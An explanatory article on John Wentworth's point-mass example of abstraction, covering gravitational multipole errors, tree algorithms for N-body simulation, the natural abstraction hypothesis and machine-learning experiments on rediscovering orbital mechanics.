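# Wentworth's point-mass example: abstraction as the information that matters at a distance

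## What is the point-mass example, and where does it come from?

The point-mass example uses gravity to explain what it means to describe something abstractly. An astronomer who wants to predict the Sun's path treats every other star as a point mass, an idealised body with mass and position but no size or internal structure. A real star is a ball of plasma with roughly 10^57 particles, but almost none of that detail affects the Sun, light years away. The astronomer keeps the star's total mass, its centre of mass (the average position of its matter, weighted by mass) and its momentum, and drops the rest.

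John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, presented the example in a series of posts on the web forum LessWrong in 2020. He wrote about stars, though people retelling it often say "planets". An abstraction here is a description that drops most of a system's detail but still answers some class of questions about it. The detailed description (every particle of the star) is the low-level model, and the reduced one (a few numbers) is the high-level model.

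### Why Wentworth wanted a theory of abstraction

In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth traced his interest in abstraction partly to biology. Biologists say that the bacterium E. coli gathers information about its surroundings and makes decisions, but they model it with large systems of equations in which nobody can point to a goal or a belief. Neural networks present the same puzzle. Wentworth wanted a principled way to recover such a system's model of the world from its low-level workings.

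Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, described the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it acts in. Such an agent needs a model of the world small enough to fit inside that world. Wentworth replied in August 2019, in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, that most of the problems of embedded agents are problems of abstraction. A paper map of New York can't show every atom of the streets, so the map-maker has to leave information out. A theory of abstraction should specify what can be left out without making the answers wrong. The agent also needs models with several levels, so that it can think about a table, its planks or its atoms and move between levels without contradicting itself.

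### A definition that let in too much

The sequence of posts that followed, *Abstraction 2020*, opens with Wentworth's *What is Abstraction?* (2019). Its examples are a gas, a logic gate, a game of tennis, an algebraic formula and a street map, and it doesn't discuss gravity. Wentworth defines an abstraction by its queries, the questions about the world that someone uses a model to answer, usually with a probability. Given a low-level model M and a set of queries Q, the smallest adequate high-level model keeps exactly the information in M that bears on Q, which is equivalent to the full list of probabilities P[Q|M]. For a gas near equilibrium, the queries are combinations of large-scale measurements such as pressure. The temperature, volume and number of particles are enough to answer them.

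In the tennis and street-map examples, Wentworth chose the queries by looking at what the high-level model could answer. He conceded that if this is allowed, anything can serve as a map of anything. For example, a log of the temperature in one cubic metre of a star's core would count as an abstraction of the whole star, as long as every query was about that cubic metre. Nothing in the definition makes the log a worse abstraction than the star's total mass.

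Wentworth's idea was that some large sets of queries all need roughly the same information. He called these cases "natural abstractions", the phrase that gave his later hypothesis its name, but he did not yet have a general way to identify such sets. In the comments, a reader asked whether a summary would still count if someone encrypted it and hid the key behind a very hard computation. Wentworth replied that he was ignoring limits on computing power. His definition concerns what information a summary contains, regardless of how hard it is to use.

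### The stars arrive

The repair came in March 2020, in Wentworth's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. He now proposed that abstraction in practice means keeping the information that is relevant to things far away and discarding the rest. The stars first appear here, alongside more everyday examples. Someone who types "4+3" into a computer can ignore the exact voltages in the processor, because they affect things more than a few microns away only through the numbers they encode. A driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the Los Angeles end of the trip knowing only which highway she will take and roughly when she will arrive. Wentworth later gave a talk with the same title that used billiards, electronics and a pencil as examples, so the idea does not depend on astronomy.

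In the March version the astronomer keeps two things, the total mass and the location of the centre of mass. Momentum joins them on 29 April, in Wentworth's *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* (2020), and the longer list reappears in June in *Public Static: What is Abstraction?* (2020), which he wrote as a more presentable statement of the theory. He does not explain the addition, but the physics suggests a reason. If particle i has mass mᵢ, position rᵢ and velocity vᵢ, then the three quantities are:

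- total mass: M = Σ mᵢ
- centre of mass: R = (1/M) Σ mᵢrᵢ
- momentum: p = Σ mᵢvᵢ

The star's pull on the Sun at this moment depends, to a good approximation, only on M and R. A trajectory also depends on the pull at later moments, so the astronomer has to know where the star will be. The velocity of its centre of mass is p/M, so after a time t the star will be near R + (p/M)t, provided nothing has bent its path much. This motion matters over astronomical times. A star moving at 20 kilometres a second relative to the Sun, an ordinary speed in our part of the galaxy, covers about 67 light years in a million years, while the nearest star is only a little over four light years away.

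A later piece fits this reading. Wentworth (2023), in *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system*, looked at the gravitational potential of a cluster of particles at a single instant. For very distant clusters he named the centre of mass as a sufficient summary, with no mention of momentum. (Total mass could drop out as well, because the particles all had the same fixed mass.)

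With momentum, the summary of a star comes to seven numbers: one for mass, three for position and three for momentum.

### The condition, read for a star

The June post puts the idea into one line:

P[Y|X] = P[Y|f(X)] for every Y that is far away from X

Here X is the complete state of the star, meaning the position and velocity of every particle. The function f computes the summary, so f(X) is the seven numbers. Y is something far from the star the astronomer may want to predict, such as the Sun's position a thousand years from now. The left side is the probability distribution she should assign to Y if she knew X, and the right side is the one she should assign if she knew only the seven numbers. The equation requires the two to be equal, so once she has the summary, no further fact about the star's interior should change her forecast. For real stars this holds only approximately, with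 an error that depends on the star's shape and distance.

Wentworth's set-up also includes a set of variables Z near X that carry X's influence outwards. He assumes these variables are noisy, and that the noise wipes out the fine detail before it reaches Y. On a computer chip, Z consists of the voltages in neighbouring components. Wentworth does not say what Z is for a star, and the set-up fits that case less well. In Newton's theory, a star pulls on the Sun directly. The equation can still hold to a good approximation, because the fine detail fades with distance even without noise.

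The "far away" condition addresses the weakness of the 2019 definition by changing the order of choosing. The modeller first decides which variables count as near the star, and f then has to work for every query about the remaining variables. The temperature log from the core now fails, because the astronomer can't get the star's mass from it and so can't work out the star's pull on the Sun. Wentworth stresses in June that the condition also has a practical benefit, because a user can tell which questions the high-level model will answer correctly without first working out each one in the low-level model.

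The modeller still has some freedom in deciding what "near" means. In March Wentworth allowed it to refer to space, time or a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence which. In the AXRP interview he described distance more generally, using a series of nested shells around the system. Whatever is inside a shell, technically called a Markov blanket, can affect the outside only through that shell. Moving further away means passing through more shells. The host, Daniel Filan, observed that shells can be packed tightly or loosely, so they give no way to say whether something is three units away or ten. Wentworth agreed. His theorem is about what happens in the limit, and the shells only define what it means to go further out.

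Filan also asked about a house with a directional antenna that broadcasts an episode of *The Simpsons*. Far from the house, a cone of air in one direction contains the whole episode and the air elsewhere contains none of it. Wentworth accepted that shells extended in different directions can give different abstractions of the same house.

Starlight raises a similar problem. It carries information about a star's surface temperature and chemical composition across the galaxy, and astronomers routinely read that information from the spectrum. If Y can be a reading on a distant telescope, the seven numbers are not enough, and the condition fails as written. The example needs a second restriction, to queries about motion, which Wentworth stated in a comment under the April post.

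### Averaging over a star, and rearranging it

Whether one piece of information is relevant can depend on the value of another. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth gives the example of a program that returns one of two variables depending on some condition, which leaves it unclear whether the variable it doesn't return is relevant. Keeping everything that might matter in any possible case would leave very little to discard, so he averages over whatever is nearby. An astronomer who wants to know how one small lump of a star affects the Sun's path can average over the likely arrangements of the other lumps and ask what difference this lump then makes, without knowing their exact arrangement.

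So far the condition covers prediction. A planner also needs to know what would happen if she changed something. In the version for interventions, setting X to x has the same effect on far-away things as setting it to x′ whenever f(x) = f(x′). For the star, someone could stir the interior in any way that leaves the seven numbers unchanged, and the Sun would follow the same path. The rule also has to hold under interventions elsewhere, since the driver may be weighing several routes through Los Angeles while the San Francisco end is still undecided.

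This requirement is too strong if taken strictly. Wentworth notes in *Public Static* that nobody expects fluid dynamics to keep working if every molecule in a small region is pushed into one corner of it. Similarly, stretching a star into a rod a light year long would change its pull on a nearby star, even if its mass, centre of mass and momentum stayed the same. Wentworth's weaker version replaces "any state with the same summary" with a random draw from the low-level states compatible with that summary. Under a reasonable distribution, almost all such draws look like ordinary stars.

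### Many stars at once

An astronomer usually has more than one star to deal with. Call the low-level states of two distant stars X₁ and X₂, and their summaries H₁ and H₂. If the condition holds in both directions, the joint distribution splits up:

P[X₁, X₂] = P[H₁, H₂] · P[X₁|H₁] · P[X₂|H₂]

The first factor on the right relates the two summaries and contains all the gravitational interaction between the stars. Each of the other factors describes the interior of one star given its own summary, so the interiors are independent of each other once the summaries are known.

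The derivation starts with the chain rule, P[X₁, X₂] = P[X₁] · P[X₂|X₁], and the condition lets us replace X₁ with H₁ in the last term. Bayes' rule turns P[X₂|H₁] into P[X₂] · P[H₁|X₂] / P[H₁], and we can likewise replace X₂ with H₂ in P[H₁|X₂]. Since X₁ fixes H₁, the ratio P[X₁]/P[H₁] is P[X₁|H₁], and the same holds for the other star. The remaining factors multiply to P[H₁, H₂]. Wentworth proves the general case by adding one far-apart variable at a time, and says he has found this form the most useful starting point for his thinking.

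### Two identical stars

*Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* discusses two copies of one program. Wentworth argues there that if we describe just one copy as an agent and ignore how its code works, the abstraction leaks, because the ignored details are the same in the other copy. A reader objected that independence seemed a strange thing to require of stars. If two stars ten light years away happened to be identical, the reader asked, surely that would not make a calculation of the Sun's trajectory any less valid?

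Wentworth's reply has two parts. The Sun's trajectory is a single query, he says, while an abstraction should hold for a whole class of them. For stars he takes the class to be questions about their motion while they are far apart, which excludes cases where stars come close enough for tides to tear them up. He then separates chance resemblance from systematic correlation. Two independent dice sometimes show the same number, and two stars may happen to match. The abstraction fails only if the details of one star are a guide to the details of the other over and above what the summaries already provide. He offers a test, which starts from low-level data about star 1 and asks what they reveal about star 2:

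1. Use the data to work out the high-level variables of star 1.
2. Use the high-level model to predict the high-level variables of star 2.
3. Use those to update the low-level picture of star 2.

The result should be the same as going straight from the low-level data on one star to the low-level state of the other. In his example, an astronomer accounting for other stars' influence on the Sun's flares should not need to know about the flares on those stars. If her predictions did depend on them, the usual abstraction would have broken down.

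The last step surprised the reader, who was used to computer science, where an abstraction discards the low-level detail. In Wentworth's scheme, the summary still carries information about what it leaves out. For example, a star's mass is a good guide to how hot its core is.

Real stars probably fail the strict form of the test. Stars born from the same cloud of gas share much of their chemistry, so the composition of one is evidence about the composition of the other even when both masses are known. This doesn't make a forecast of the Sun's path less accurate, so the independence condition is much stricter than accurate predictions of motion require. Wentworth had noticed the same gap in his argument about the two programs. Their outcome depends only on what the programs output, and he wrote in the post that he did not yet see why correlations between their inner workings should matter,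 which he called "kind of embarrassing".

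## Why are total mass and centre of mass enough at a distance, and when are they not?

Newton's law of gravity lets us calculate how much an astronomer loses by dropping a star's interior. Each particle of the star contributes to the gravitational potential, the energy that a one-kilogram test body would have at a given place. The pull at that place is the rate at which the potential changes with position. Choose an origin somewhere inside the star. Let r be the distance from the origin to the observer, dᵢ the distance from the origin to particle i, and θᵢ the angle between those two lines. If the observer is further out than every particle, the potential is a series:

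Φ = −(G/r) · [M + (1/r) Σ mᵢdᵢ cos θᵢ + (1/r²) Σ mᵢdᵢ²(3cos²θᵢ − 1)/2 + …]

Here G is the gravitational constant, and the first term in the brackets is the total mass. The sum in the second term is M times the distance from the origin to the centre of mass, measured along the line of sight. This sum is zero if we put the origin at the centre of mass, which is why the summary has to use that point. If the astronomer placed the star's mass a distance δ too near, her relative error in the pull would be about 2δ/r, and doubling the distance would only halve it.

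The third term is the quadrupole, the first correction that depends on the body's shape. For a body of radius s at distance r, it is at most about (s/r)² of the first term, so doubling the distance cuts its relative size to a quarter. Each later term is smaller by another factor of s/r. Specifying the mass takes one number, the centre of mass three, the quadrupole five and the next term seven. The series has no natural last term, so where the astronomer stops depends on her distance and the error she can accept.

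### Round bodies and dumbbells

In 1687 Newton proved that a sphere pulls on anything outside it exactly as if all its mass were at its centre, provided its density depends only on the distance from the centre. This result, the shell theorem, therefore applies even to a sphere with a dense core and less dense outer layers.

A short modern proof uses Gauss's law, which says that the inward pull, added up over any closed surface, equals 4πG times the mass inside. By symmetry, a round body of mass M pulls equally hard everywhere on a sphere of radius r around it. The sphere's area is 4πr², so the pull is GM/r². The argument doesn't require r to be large. If the Sun shrank to the size of the Earth, stayed round and lost no mass, the planets would keep their orbits.

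In *Public Static* Wentworth describes a special case he calls exact abstraction. It has a hard boundary, with no noisy variables in between and no notion of "far away". His examples come from programming and algebra. In programming, the rest of a program depends on a function's inputs and outputs, not on how the function works. He doesn't list gravity, but a perfectly round star would qualify for questions about motion, with its surface as the boundary.

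Real bodies aren't perfectly round, so it helps to work out the error for a shape as far from round as possible. Split a star into two points of mass M/2, each at distance a from the centre, and line them up with the observer. One point is then at distance r − a and the other at r + a, and the true pull is:

(GM/2) · [1/(r − a)² + 1/(r + a)²] = (GM/r²) · (1 + e²)/(1 − e²)², where e = a/r

For small e the last factor is close to 1 + 3e², the square law that the series predicts.

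| Distance from the dumbbell | Excess of the true pull over a point mass |
|---|---|
| r = 2a | 122% |
| r = 10a | about 3% |
| r = 100a | about 0.03% |
| Proxima Centauri's distance, with a equal to the Sun's radius | about 1 part in 10^15 |

From the side, the same dumbbell pulls less than a point mass would, by about 1.5% at r = 10a. Averaged over all directions, the error is zero, again by Gauss's law.

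Suppose a dumbbell with the Sun's mass stayed for a million years at the distance of Proxima, the nearest star to the Sun. Its pull would move the Sun by roughly 270 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, and treating the dumbbell as a point mass would put that figure off by about four centimetres. Real stars are much rounder than dumbbells, so the error for them is even smaller.

The Earth's total mass and centre of mass are almost enough to describe its pull on the Moon, but not its pull on a satellite in low orbit. The Earth bulges at the equator, where its radius is about 21 kilometres greater than at the poles. For a satellite in low orbit, r is hardly more than s, and the bulge has a large effect. It turns the plane of the International Space Station's orbit by about five degrees a day. Operators of many Earth-observation satellites use this effect by choosing orbits that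 turn by about one degree a day, which keeps the orbit at a fixed angle to the Sun through the year. The Moon is sixty Earth radii away, and the bulge turns its orbital plane by only about two thousandths of a degree a year, compared with about 19 degrees a year from the Sun's pull.

### The point mass as an algorithm

Astronomers have built this trade-off into their software. To simulate N bodies directly, a computer has to work out the pull between every pair, so the work grows as N². Barnes and Hut (1986), in *A hierarchical O(N log N) force-calculation algorithm*, described a method whose work grows only as N log N. It runs as follows:

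1. Enclose all the bodies in a cube. Divide any cube that holds more than one body into eight smaller cubes, and continue until every body is alone.
2. For each cube, compute the total mass and the centre of mass of the bodies inside.
3. To find the pull on one body, start with the largest cube. If its width divided by its distance is below a chosen threshold, treat everything in it as a single point mass. Otherwise open it and apply the same test to the cubes inside.

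A threshold of zero opens every cube and brings back the direct sum. With a higher threshold, the program runs faster but makes larger errors. *The effects of stochastic forces on the evolution of planetary systems* (2010), a study that used such a code, states that only the total mass and centre of mass of a distant box matter, as Wentworth does for a star. Many codes also include the next term in the series. Dubinski (1996), in *A Parallel Tree Code*, describes storing extra terms for each cube, typically up to the quadrupole.

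The tree method saves work because the tree of cubes deepens slowly as bodies are added. *On Distributed Gravitational N-Body Simulations* (2022) explains that a body sits on average about log N levels down, and the work of finding the pull on it grows at the same rate. For a simulation with a million particles, Dubinski puts the typical number of interactions at about 1,000 per particle, compared with 999,999 for the direct method. Going from one million bodies to ten million multiplies the direct method's work by 100, but the tree method's by only about 12. *Computational Gravitational Dynamics with Modern Numerical Accelerators* (2014) reports that the largest simulations by then were approaching 100 billion objects, enough to represent the Milky Way star by star.

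The cubes are arbitrary. The program redraws them at every time step, and a boundary may cut through a cluster of stars. Total mass and centre of mass still summarise whatever is inside about as well as they would summarise a real cluster of the same width. So a point mass working for some region is weak evidence that the region contains a single object. "Far" is also relative to the body being considered, so in the same time step the program may treat a cube as one point for a distant body and open it for a nearby one.

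### What removes the detail?

In Wentworth's 2020 account, noise wipes out fine detail. Computer chips have plenty of this noise, but the nearly empty space between stars adds very little noise to gravity. The star's detail disappears for two other reasons.

Some details of a star's interior have no effect on its gravity outside. If a round lump of matter anywhere inside the star swells or shrinks evenly about its own centre, the shell theorem shows that its pull on everything outside the lump stays the same. The star's outside field therefore stays the same too, whatever the star's overall shape. Infinitely many different interiors have exactly the same outside field, and even perfect gravity measurements just above the surface couldn't distinguish them. Geophysicists have the same problem when they infer the density of buried rock from gravity surveys, so they need other evidence, such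 as seismic waves, to choose among the possible densities.

The remaining detail, the shape terms, still affects the pull at a distance, but too weakly to matter. At Proxima's distance, the pulls of the dumbbell and a round star differ only in about the fifteenth digit. An observer who could measure the pull exactly and knew about everything else pulling on the Sun could in principle recover the shape, but no real observer comes close. Astronomers know Proxima's mass, one of the seven numbers, only to within a few per cent, and that uncertainty is more than ten trillion times larger than the error from ignoring the shape.

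Noise does matter, but not in the way Wentworth describes. A 25-tonne boulder at the Earth's distance from the Sun would pull on the Sun with about as much force as the difference between the dumbbell's pull and the round star's. Nobody tracks every such boulder, and uncertainty about them hides the star's shape. The boulders do this by adding their own pull to the star's, not by scrambling a signal on its way from the star to the Sun.

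A reader of *Public Static* raised the general issue using the example of a brick wall six feet in front of someone. It seemed odd to the reader to say that the wall is "noisy" and wipes out the variables behind it. The natural word is "opaque". Both descriptions satisfy Wentworth's equation, the reader added, so the mathematics isn't affected. That seems right, but the reason the information is unavailable determines how the abstraction can fail. A closer observer or a better instrument will pick up detail that is merely faint, but no measurement of gravity will distinguish interiors with identical fields, so the astronomer needs another kind of signal, such as starlight.

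Daniel Filan raised a more basic version of this worry in the 2022 AXRP interview, asking why anyone inside the universe would be uncertain about anything if physics is deterministic. Wentworth answered with the example of billiards. A person with a ruler can't tell whether a ball is in one place or a nanometre to the side, and after a few collisions that difference matters. Filan replied that in many-worlds quantum mechanics, which he accepts, two different starting states never turn into the same later state. Wentworth agreed that the system itself doesn't merge states. He said the merging happens between the system and the observer, because many states of the table lead to the same observation.

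Filan was not satisfied. Chaos makes the balls' paths depend very finely on their starting positions, so in a sense the balls measure those positions extremely well. Filan is a physical system too, and he wanted to know why he doesn't do the same. Wentworth's last answer was that a person has far fewer atoms than the rest of the universe, so a person's state can't encode the state of everything else unless everything else has an extremely simple structure. Filan suggested that the universe began in a low-entropy state, which might be easy to encode. Wentworth said he didn't know about this. Most cosmologists do accept a low-entropy beginning, so Filan's exception is possible in principle, but no astronomer could use it to work out the inside of a particular star.

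Wentworth's reply about limited measurement fits the star better than his original account does. The seven numbers determine the leading digits of the star's pull, and the star's shape affects only digits far too small for an astronomer to measure. This holds even if the physics is deterministic and the space around the star is empty.

### Close encounters and tides

The point-mass approximation fails most obviously when bodies come close together. A mass M at distance r from a body of radius s pulls the body's near side more strongly than its centre, and the difference is about 2GMs/r³. This tidal force stretches the body, so a star that would be round on its own is no longer round, and the shell theorem stops applying to it.

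Even mild tides can have large effects over long periods. The Moon raises tides on the Earth, and friction in the oceans slows the Earth's spin and pushes the Moon outwards by about 3.8 centimetres a year. The rate depends on the shapes of the ocean basins, which total mass and centre of mass leave out. At today's rate, the Moon would move out by a tenth of its present distance in a billion years. We can ignore tides when forecasting the Moon's position next century, unless the forecast has to be very precise, but we need to include them when reconstructing the history of its orbit.

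Strong enough tides destroy the object. A star like the Sun is torn apart if it passes within about 100 solar radii of a black hole of a million solar masses. Part of the debris falls back towards the hole and the rest escapes, so a single centre of mass can't be used to predict where the matter goes. In a borderline case, the star's survival depends on how dense its core is, so the astronomer would need to know its internal structure to tell whether she could still treat it as a point. Wentworth excluded such cases by limiting the queries to stars that stay far apart.

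Crowding also limits the tree method. *Computational Gravitational Dynamics with Modern Numerical Accelerators* warns that the largest tree simulations are not accurate enough to follow the intricate motions in dense stellar systems, even though they have enough particles to represent the whole galaxy.

### Chaos

The error from neglecting a term can also grow over time. In a chaotic system, very small changes lead to very large differences later, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) calls sensitive dependence. The planets' orbits have this property, and in the inner solar system an error grows roughly tenfold every ten million years.

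In *Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth* (2009), Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated the next five billion years of the solar system 2,501 times, changing the starting size of Mercury's orbit by only 0.38 millimetres from one run to the next. In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that the planet could hit Venus or the Sun. In one of those runs, all the inner planets' orbits became unstable after about 3.3 billion years, and a collision with the Earth became possible.

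The Sun's spin flattens it very slightly, and the point mass leaves this out. The flattening changes the Sun's pull on Mercury by about five parts in 100 billion, which is almost four thousand times the change in pull from moving Mercury by those 0.38 millimetres. So a flattening too small to notice in a forecast for next year can determine where Mercury is after a few hundred million years. Wentworth's condition fails for a query that far ahead, because the complete state of every particle would give a completely different forecast from the point mass.

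However, nobody knows the solar system's complete state. An astronomer who adds the Sun's flattening to her model still has errors in the planets' masses and positions, and chaos magnifies those too. With or without the extra term, she cannot say where on its orbit Mercury will be and can only give odds, as Laskar and Gastineau did. Measuring today's orbits ten times more precisely would extend her forecast of the planets' positions by only about ten million years.

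## How does the example support the natural abstraction hypothesis?

The natural abstraction hypothesis extends the lesson of the star to most of the physical world and to many kinds of mind. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, split it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits in a summary much smaller than the system itself.
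- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. He treats convergence as more mathematical and hopes to prove theorems about it, using experiments to help find out which theorems to aim for.

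The post uses a resistor, a box of gas, a gear and a sled as its examples, rather than arguing from gravity. An engineer can model a resistor with the rule V = IR instead of tracking all its molecules, and a gear with its angle of rotation instead of tracking all its atoms. A sled's speed could conceivably depend on billions of variables, but controlling perhaps a dozen of them is enough to make the speed repeatable. The post mentions stars only in its list of things that might affect the sled but don't.

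### From one star to many minds

The star does suggest an argument for the hypothesis, though Wentworth didn't spell it out. It has three premises:

- Gravity determines which facts about a star affect distant motion, and to a very good approximation they are the seven numbers. This supports abstractability, for one kind of object and one class of queries.
- Any mind that predicts distant motion accurately needs those numbers or something equivalent. This supports convergence.
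- Human astronomers describe stars with the same numbers. This supports human-compatibility.

If all three are true, an alien or an AI that predicts the motion of stars will end up with much the same high-level model as a human astronomer.

The premise about astronomers is true, but it gives little support to human-compatibility, which concerns everyday concepts. People named Sirius thousands of years before anyone could estimate its mass. Their concept of a star came from a point of light with a certain brightness and colour, and neither is among the seven numbers.

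The premise about prediction is weakest at the phrase "something equivalent". For a planet much lighter than its star, Newton's theory gives GM = 4π²a³/T², where a is half the long axis of the orbit and T is the time the planet takes to go round. Kepler discovered in 1618 that a³/T² is the same for all the Sun's planets. He therefore had a quantity proportional to the Sun's mass without having Newton's concept of mass or his law of gravity. Two minds can hold the same information but organise it differently, and convergence requires them to share the summaries too.

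### The telephone theorem

*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021), published a few months after the project introduction, gives a mathematical reason to expect that little information survives at a distance. The name comes from the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Call the original message M₀ and the version that reaches the nth player Mₙ. Each player hears only the previous one, so Mₙ₊₁ can't contain more information about M₀ than Mₙ does. Since the amount of information never rises and can't go below zero, it must approach a limit. Far down the line, whatever information remains passes from player to player almost perfectly.

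Wentworth also worked out what perfect transmission requires. Some feature of each message must always match a feature of the next:

f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1

This feature also has to contain all the information that Mₙ gives about M₀. Wentworth calls such a match a deterministic constraint. In a box of gas, collisions scramble the positions and velocities of the molecules, but the energy, the volume and the number of molecules stay the same, so only these three quantities are useful for long-term predictions. *The Plan*, an update from December 2025, still calls gas the programme's canonical example.

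The match only has to become exact in the limit, so information can also survive through copying. In Wentworth's illustration, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, then two more to match each of those, and so on. Each cut adds an independent error with variance σ². After many rounds, any single piece is a poor record of the original length, but the average length of all the pieces in round n has an error variance of σ²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which is always less than that of a single cut.

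The star fits the theorem less neatly than the gas does. Suppose Mₙ is the state of an isolated star after n years. Its mass and momentum stay constant and its centre of mass moves at a steady speed, so all seven numbers survive. But the star's internal energy and spin (the angular momentum about its own centre) also survive, and the point-mass summary contains neither. In Newton's theory, spin affects a star's pull on other bodies only by flattening the star slightly. In general relativity, a spinning star also drags space around with it, but this effect fades faster with distance than the pull does. So angular momentum meets the theorem's condition even though an astronomer can ignore it when calculating a distant star's path.

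The theorem implies that even more information survives as we move outwards in space. Let Mₙ be the gravitational field on the nth of a series of larger and larger spheres around the star. In empty space, the field on one sphere determines the field on the next, so the star's quadrupole survives along with its mass. The quadrupole's effect weakens with distance, but at a known rate. Wentworth's toaster example shows why this doesn't count as a loss. The air some distance from a toaster is systematically cooler than the toaster, and an observer who knows this can correct for it. Under the theorem, information about the star's shape is lost only if we add a limit on how precisely the observer can measure.

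One reader of *The Telephone Theorem* called its mathematics "pretty tautological", while granting that the proof was not trivial. In the reader's summary, someone who wants to infer M₀ from Mₙ needs to keep only the probabilities for M₀ given Mₙ, and these eventually stop changing much. These probabilities are sufficient by definition. Wentworth would like to replace them with recognisable quantities such as temperature or pressure, but the reader had no idea how to find such quantities in a general system. The reader also pointed out that the theorem is about inferring M₀ from the far end of the chain. An astronomer wants to use a nearby description of the star to predict many distant things, and the theorem doesn't establish how much of that description she can discard.

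The theorem also doesn't show that the surviving information is small. If every player repeats the message perfectly, the whole message survives. When critics raised this in 2023, Wentworth conceded that he had relied on his intuitions about physics in assuming that deterministic constraints would be few in practice, and that this was arguably false in general. He also agreed that a theory of abstraction has to work at finite distances, and said that extending his results to them had been harder than he expected. The case for abstractability in the star example therefore depends on the law of gravity, and the theorem adds little to it.

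### What a telescope adds

The seven numbers leave out everything that starlight reveals, so the summary of a star also depends on the observer's instruments. An astronomer with only a very sensitive gravity meter will keep a different summary of the same star than one who also has a telescope, although the laws of physics are the same for both.

The telephone theorem doesn't exclude starlight. Light carries many copies of the same information, much like the pieces of string. A star like the Sun, 33 light years away, sends roughly 100 million visible photons a second through every square metre facing it on Earth, and astronomers can average over them to measure the star's temperature precisely. Because a star shines in every direction, Wentworth's point in the AXRP interview that different directions can give different abstractions doesn't exclude starlight either.

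*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) turns this sort of case into a general objection. If one system has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white one, only the first will form the concept "blue". The essay makes similar points about a system's surroundings, memory and goals, and concludes that minds share abstractions mainly because the minds themselves are alike. A defender could restrict the hypothesis to minds that are similar in all these respects, but according to the essay, this would bring it close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

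Wentworth replied that two systems do need to interact with mostly the same environment, but they don't need similar senses. The more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be before their abstractions converge. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as our abilities grew. Similarly, astronomers detected the companion of Sirius first by its gravity and then by its light. Friedrich Bessel inferred in 1844 that it existed from a wobble in the motion of Sirius, and Alvan Graham Clark saw it through a telescope in 1862.

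Goals raise a harder problem. The essay describes two hypothetical programs that control a grid of 36 pixels, with the same small amount of memory. One earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, the other for making the rim white and the middle black. It predicts that the first program will divide the grid into top and bottom, and the second into rim and middle.

Another researcher had made a similar argument to Wentworth in February 2024, saying that pressure is a useful summary of a gas for people who care about large-scale behaviour, but not for someone who cares where one particular molecule is. Wentworth answered that caring about the molecule makes no difference, because chaos prevents anyone from predicting its later position better than pressure, volume and temperature allow, unless they start with extraordinarily precise measurements. He agreed that the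 observer's senses limit which summaries are available. He added that some goals reward general intelligence. For example, if players learn only near the end of a game what counts as winning, they have reason to learn many abstractions early, because any of them may turn out to be useful.

The answer about the molecule doesn't apply to the star. A gas soon loses almost everything except its pressure, volume and temperature, but a star's composition and surface temperature change so slowly that a distant astronomer can keep measuring them. Someone who wants to know whether a planet is warm enough for liquid water needs the star's light output, which the seven numbers don't include. A capable observer with many possible goals would keep these facts as well as the seven numbers. This is compatible with Wentworth's hypothesis, but it means physics determines the seven-number summary only after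 someone has decided to ask about motion.

Wentworth's reply to the essay also makes the hypothesis easier to test. He expects each environment to have a definite, discrete set of natural abstractions, of which weaker agents use only some. He says a standard way to falsify the hypothesis would be to find systems with fairly general abilities that fail to converge when their goals, constraints or selection pressures differ.

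### Learners trained on orbits

In the 2021 project introduction, Wentworth proposed testing convergence by training a predictor in a simulated world whose abstractions are known, then looking for those abstractions inside the predictor. Planetary orbits suit this test well because we know that mass and Newton's law explain them. In experiments so far, predicting orbits accurately has not been enough for a model to learn both mass and the force law. These experiments also start with planets already represented as points with coordinates, so they don't test whether a learner would reduce a ball of particles to a point.

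The most successful attempt gave the learner a lot of help. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a neural network on 30 years of NASA data for 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. A program then searched for a short formula that matched the forces the network had learned, and found Newton's law of gravitation. The network also estimated the bodies' masses, with an average error of 9.1%, which fell to 1.6% when the researchers put the formula into the network and fitted the masses again. But they had given each body exactly one adjustable number and made the network divide the force on the body by that number, as in F = ma. They had also built in Newton's rule that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other. The network had to find the values of the masses, but it didn't have to discover that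 it should look for one such number per body.

The mass estimates were worst for bodies that hardly affect any others in the data, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. This detail fits the point-mass example well, because a learner can find out a body's mass only if that mass has an effect elsewhere.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, without building in any physics. Its only training data were the positions of the bodies in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained copies of it on 100 small new tasks, each based on the true masses, relative positions and velocities. If the network had organised orbits around these quantities, the copies should have given similar answers for planets in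 similar states, but they often did not.

Next they trained the network to output the strength of the gravitational force and searched for a formula that described its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and didn't depend on distance. When a simple method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

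Part of this failure was unavoidable, because the orbits contained almost no information about the planets' masses. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. Vafa and colleagues also tried a fairer version, with two bodies of comparable mass circling their common centre of mass. The ratio of the bodies' distances from that centre gives the ratio of their masses, and the size and period of the orbit give the total mass. The network could in principle have inferred both masses, but the resulting formula, with force proportional to m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

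The researchers also ran a small test on three large language models, including OpenAI's o3. They gave each model an orbit and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. Those models are well behind today's, so this is weak evidence about current systems.

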